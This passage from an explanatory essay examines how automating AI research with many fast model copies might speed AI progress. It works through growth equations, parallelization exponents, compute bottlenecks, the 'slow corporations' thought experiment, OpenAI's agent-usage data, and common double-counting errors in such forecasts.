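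Amodei expected AI, in the form of millions of very fast geniuses, to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up. He did not simply multiply speed, numbers and quality together, because experiments take time, data may be missing, and people and laws can slow progress. His tenfold figure already includes those delays, so a forecaster who starts from it should not subtract them again.

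### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a superintelligence's *direct reach*, which is what it can do by itself, from its *indirect reach*, which is what it can do by first building another kind of system. He does not firmly rank the three forms by direct reach, because that depends on how fast, how large or how clever each system is. Other things being equal, he expects a fast mind to do best at long chains of steps and a group to do best at jobs that divide into parts. He suggests that a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that neither of the others could solve in practice. But he argues that all three have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually invent the technology to create the others.

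Bostrom's claim that each form of superintelligence could create the others follows almost directly from his definitions, provided that people can build superintelligence at all. If people can build each form, a speed superintelligence could do so sooner, and a collective superintelligence should do so better than any existing group. The condition is necessary because people might lack some ability that building a quality superintelligence requires, just as Vinge's sped-up dog would still lack human insight.

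Equal indirect reach is little help in predicting dates, however. Bostrom accepts that humanity today has the same indirect reach, if it is ever going to build a superintelligence. He adds that any of the three forms could create the others sooner than people could create the first. How much sooner depends on the route. For example, a fast mind that wants more copies of itself might need a chip factory that takes three years to build. At 10,000 times human speed, it has 30,000 subjective years to plan, but it still waits three years for the chips. If it instead makes its own program ten times as efficient, it can run ten times as many copies on the chips it already has.

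AI companies already make this kind of conversion. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute", which counts more efficient programs as if they were extra hardware. They attribute a yearly factor of 1.5 to better chips, 2.5 to larger investments and 3 to better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. A company can use a tenfold gain to run ten times as many copies, let each copy think for longer or train a larger model, but it cannot use the full gain for all three. If the trend lasted ten years and the whole gain went into copies, the owner of one copy today could run ten billion, more than the number of people on Earth.

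Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: larger models, new kinds of AI, large groups of agents, and AI that improves AI. They stress that several may be under way at once. Forecasters have focused most on the last route, because better software doesn't require new factories.

### Adding researchers to a growth model

Models of automated AI research commonly rest on an equation like this one:

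*g* = *c* × *R*<sup>λ</sup> / *S*<sup>β</sup>

Here *S* is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do, and *g* is its growth rate. *R* is the number of researchers, λ is the parallelization exponent, β measures how quickly further improvements get harder, and *c* is a constant.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling *S* also doubles *R*. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ − β</sup>. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, continues at a steady rate if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

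Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue for acceleration in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimate that language models double in efficiency about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training and about four for running them. They also find that the number of human researchers has probably grown more slowly. If both growth rates are roughly steady, λ/β is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. For example, if the number of researchers doubled once a year while software efficiency doubled twice, λ/β would be 2.

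Their simple model sets λ at 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher value, the exponent of about 1.4 that Naam criticizes. If its measure of research labour also includes each researcher's speed and skill, this exponent reflects more than the number of researchers.

The next table compares these values with 0.6, the middle of Ord's range for AI agents. It assumes that λ/β is 2 in every row and that the first doubling takes six months.

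| λ | Immediate gain from 100 times as many researchers | Time for ten doublings without that gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16 times | 28 months |
| 1 | 100 times | 20 months |
| 1.4 | 631 times | 15 months |

At a steady pace, ten doublings would take 60 months, so all three values of λ produce a marked acceleration. The choice of λ affects this acceleration only moderately, because past growth fixes the ratio of λ to β, but it greatly affects the initial jump. With λ at 1.4 and 100 times as many researchers, software that used to double in six months would double in about seven hours. Training a new generation of models can take months, so the equation must stop working well before that point. Eth and Davidson discuss this obstacle and expect more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs and experiments as progress continues.

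Naam tentatively estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He and Forethought disagree mainly about what to infer from past data, and neither can yet observe a company whose research is fully automated.

In the paper he published in July 2026, Trammell adds a limit that the usual equation leaves out. However many engineers join a robot factory, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes. They have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test more changes side by side. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". If *P* is the largest number of researchers that current tools can put to use, the equation becomes

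*g* = *c* × min(*R*, *P*)<sup>λ</sup> / *S*<sup>β</sup>

where min(*R*, *P*) means whichever of the two is smaller. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. *P* grows at least as fast as *R*. The usual result holds, including any explosion.
2. *P* grows more slowly than *R*, but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research. An explosion still occurs, but takes longer.
3. *P* grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress does not keep accelerating.

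Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so each doubling of software makes the next improvement about 1.41 times as hard. If *P* doubles along with software, ten doublings of software take 20 months, as in the table. If *P* rises 1.6-fold with each doubling, the ten take 37 months, and if it rises 1.41-fold, they take the full 60.

Hardly anyone has tried to measure how fast *P* grows. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and how much improving the coordination tools raises that size. The Agensh runs did the first part of this for programming, with up to 1,024 agents, but did not measure the effect of improving the tools.

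### When the chips run short

More researchers also need more computing power if each is to run experiments. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers considered a company that replaced each employee with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply the hours of thought by 900. They expected that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold progress back. But they also thought the company could use the extra labour to get considerably more out of its available chips, by choosing better projects, designing better experiments and running them on a smaller scale.

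Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how well labour can replace computing power. Their baseline model found that it can do so fairly easily. Their other model, which allows for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems, found that the two have to increase together. A common formula shows how much depends on which is right:

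output = (½*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*C*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

*L* is labour, *C* is computing power, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. If labour rises 900-fold while computing power stays the same, output rises 240-fold when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is −1, output only doubles, and even unlimited labour could not raise it further. These values of ρ are illustrations, not Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but they show why reasonable people can expect very different output from the same number of copies.

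### Slow corporations

Intuition may help where the data run out. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, observe that it is easier to imagine a company with slower researchers than one with researchers 50 times as fast. They therefore compare three companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
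|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | The median at today's leading companies | A mix like today's, after rapid hiring | All as good as the world's 100 best |
| Nvidia H100 processors | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Processor-years in total | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work by AI researchers who are 50 times as fast as people. All three companies have the same total computing power. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to achieve everything that SlowCorp could. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess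 is about 20 times as fast. If the speedup were greater than that, he thinks AutomatedCorp would probably make at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within a year.

The comparison already includes steeply diminishing returns to numbers. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp. With λ at 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger one, each changes effective labour by a factor of about three. Multiplying AutomatedCorp's factor by its 50-fold speed gives it about 160 times as much effective labour as NormalCorp, before counting its researchers' greater ability. A 20-fold speed-up is far smaller, so the guess also assumes that limited computing power removes much of the gain.

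The argument from symmetry is more doubtful. One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* notes that SlowCorp has 625,000 processors for each researcher but too little time to complete an ordinary training run. AI researchers have developed methods that suit the present ratio of staff to chips. SlowCorp would suffer from the sudden change in that ratio as well as from its shortage of labour, so judging AutomatedCorp's gains by SlowCorp's difficulties would exaggerate them. Another commenter prefers a figure of ten times to one of 20 times, because 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over.

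Greenblatt and Lifland consider a similar objection, using wheat as an example. A field yields very little with a hundredth of its usual water, but hardly any more than usual with 100 times as much. They reply that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years and was evidently useful at every stage. The commenter answers that this growth was gradual enough for AI researchers to adapt. That seems right, but AutomatedCorp would have 50 subjective years to adapt.

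Commenters also discuss whether small experiments can replace large ones. For example, researchers might never have developed tool use and reasoning, however many experiments they ran on models the size of GPT-2. Greenblatt counters that if only the largest experiments counted, most past research would be irrelevant to future systems, yet developers still use many older methods. The thought experiment makes it hard to believe that AutomatedCorp would gain almost nothing, but it does not show that 20 is the right figure. It also assumes that the copies have overcome their lack of diversity, a large assumption given how many errors and ideas they share today.

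### What more AI use did at OpenAI

OpenAI is partway between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using over $600 worth a day at public prices. Across the research organization, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked.

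Naam's exponent of about 0.1 compares the 1.6-fold rise in experiments per researcher with a 124-fold rise in the typical researcher's use of agents since December, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* also reports. But because agents did so little in December, a 124-fold increase in their work was a much smaller increase in all the work done. The exponent depends heavily on how one counts an agent:

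- If only tokens count, labour rose 124-fold and the exponent is 0.1.
- If one day of agent work equals one day of human work, labour rose from roughly 1 to 4.1 days per researcher, and the exponent is 0.33.
- If agents were worth 1% of a researcher in December and 124 times as much in August, total labour rose 2.2-fold and the exponent is 0.59.

The last of these uses an invented starting point, but it shows that the same 1.6-fold rise is consistent with very different returns. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

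OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), values the agents another way, through a survey of what researchers would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as well as a full team without them, the agents multiply the value of each remaining person by 1.67. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays a day, which would suggest a multiplier of 6.7 if each one counted as a colleague. The survey was hypothetical, but 1.67 is probably closer to the truth, because agents succeeded unaided at only 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

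The agents' contribution also depends on the stage of research. Infobae reports that the researchers on the first stage of training credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Other researchers said agents still lacked research taste, while one had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for much longer.

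Faster work inside OpenAI should eventually make its models improve faster. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's index of its models' abilities has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's progress would be about 17% faster if the indexes were comparable, but they combine different tests. The figures do not suggest that progress has sped up nearly as much as the use of agents has grown.

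### A worked example

Suppose that a company runs 10,000 copies of a model on research and that λ is 0.6. Together they do the work of 10,000<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 251, separate workers. Suppose also that each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, but that a person would spend 20% of the time waiting for things the copy cannot speed up. By Amdahl's law, each copy finishes its work

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/30) ≈ 4.4

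times as fast. If the copies are as able as the people they replace, and have many projects whose waits can overlap, their total output is 251 × 4.4, or about 1,100 times that of one person.

The copies do not necessarily finish any one project 1,100 times sooner. If a person would need ten years, including two years of waits that have to happen one after another, the copies still need two years. That is five times sooner, and neither more copies nor faster ones can shorten it further.

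Each row of the next table changes only one assumption. The last row uses 2.3, the experimental efficiency that TasteVal measured for Claude Opus 5.5, and assumes that choosing better experiments reduces thinking and waiting equally.

| Assumption changed | Total output, compared with one person | Speed-up of one long project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,108 | 5 |
| λ is 0.5 | 441 | 5 |
| λ is 0.7 | 2,784 | 5 |
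| 5% of the time is waiting | 3,076 | 20 |
| 50% of the time is waiting | 486 | 2 |
| Each copy thinks 100 times as fast | 1,208 | 5 |
| There are 100,000 copies | 4,412 | 5 |
| Each copy is 2.3 times as efficient with experiments | 2,549 | 11.5 |

For total output, λ and the waiting share matter most. Moving either across the range in the table changes the result about sixfold, and moving both changes it 40-fold, from about 190 to 7,700. Making the copies think more than three times as fast adds only 9%, because they already spend most of their time waiting. For one long project, λ hardly matters, and only less waiting or higher quality makes a noticeable difference.

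Computing power can change the ranking again. The middle column assumes that the company has enough chips for all the projects. If it can run only as many experiments as before, extra copies and speed help mainly by improving the choice of experiments. With the figure in the last row, the total gain might then be only 2.3.

Quality may also matter far more than the factor of 2.3 implies, because that figure comes from tasks that people could do. If a project depends on an idea that the original copies would never find, they will produce nothing on it, whatever λ and the waiting share are. A better model could make the project possible, and the percentages in the table don't include that gain. A forecaster should therefore estimate first whether the copies can do the work at all, then how quickly.

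The value of λ matters more in larger groups. Raising it by 0.1 multiplies the output of 10,000 copies by 2.5, and that of the 50 million people in Amodei's country by 5.9. If all 50 million worked on a single job, they would do the work of about 7,000 people at λ = 0.5 and 245,000 at λ = 0.7.

### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to count every copy as a full researcher. In the worked example, coordination alone reduces 10,000 copies to the equivalent of 251 workers. If each copy also did only half as much good work as a person, they would equal about 126 workers. Reading the 900-fold increase in Forethought's interviews as a measure of output makes the same mistake. With λ at 0.6, 30 copies are equivalent to 7.7 workers, so at 30 times human speed they would do at most 231 times as much work.

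Some forecasters make the opposite mistake and apply λ to speed as well as to numbers. Treating each of the 10,000 copies as 4.4 researchers gives 44,000 researchers, and 44,000<sup>0.6</sup> is about 610. The correct figure is about 1,100, because making each copy faster does not add to the number of researchers who must coordinate. When λ is above 1, the same mistake exaggerates the gain. It can be hard to see in models that use a single quantity for effective labour, so it is worth checking whether they treat doubling speed the same way as doubling staff.

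Forecasters can also easily count the same gain or loss twice. Greenblatt and Lifland's figure of 50 times human speed already includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so multiplying by three again for nights and weekends overstates the result. A program that becomes ten times as efficient can support ten times as many copies or a model that uses ten times as much computing, but not both. If an experiment measured λ while its agents were waiting for one another's results, the exponent already includes part of that waiting, and deducting it again through Amdahl's law makes the forecast too low.

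Finally, many forecasts compare the copies with one person when the relevant comparison is with the team they would replace. With λ at 0.6, a human team of 100 does the work of about 16 separate people. The 10,000 copies would produce 1,100 times as much as one person, but only 70 times as much as that team and about 18 times as much as a team of 1,000.
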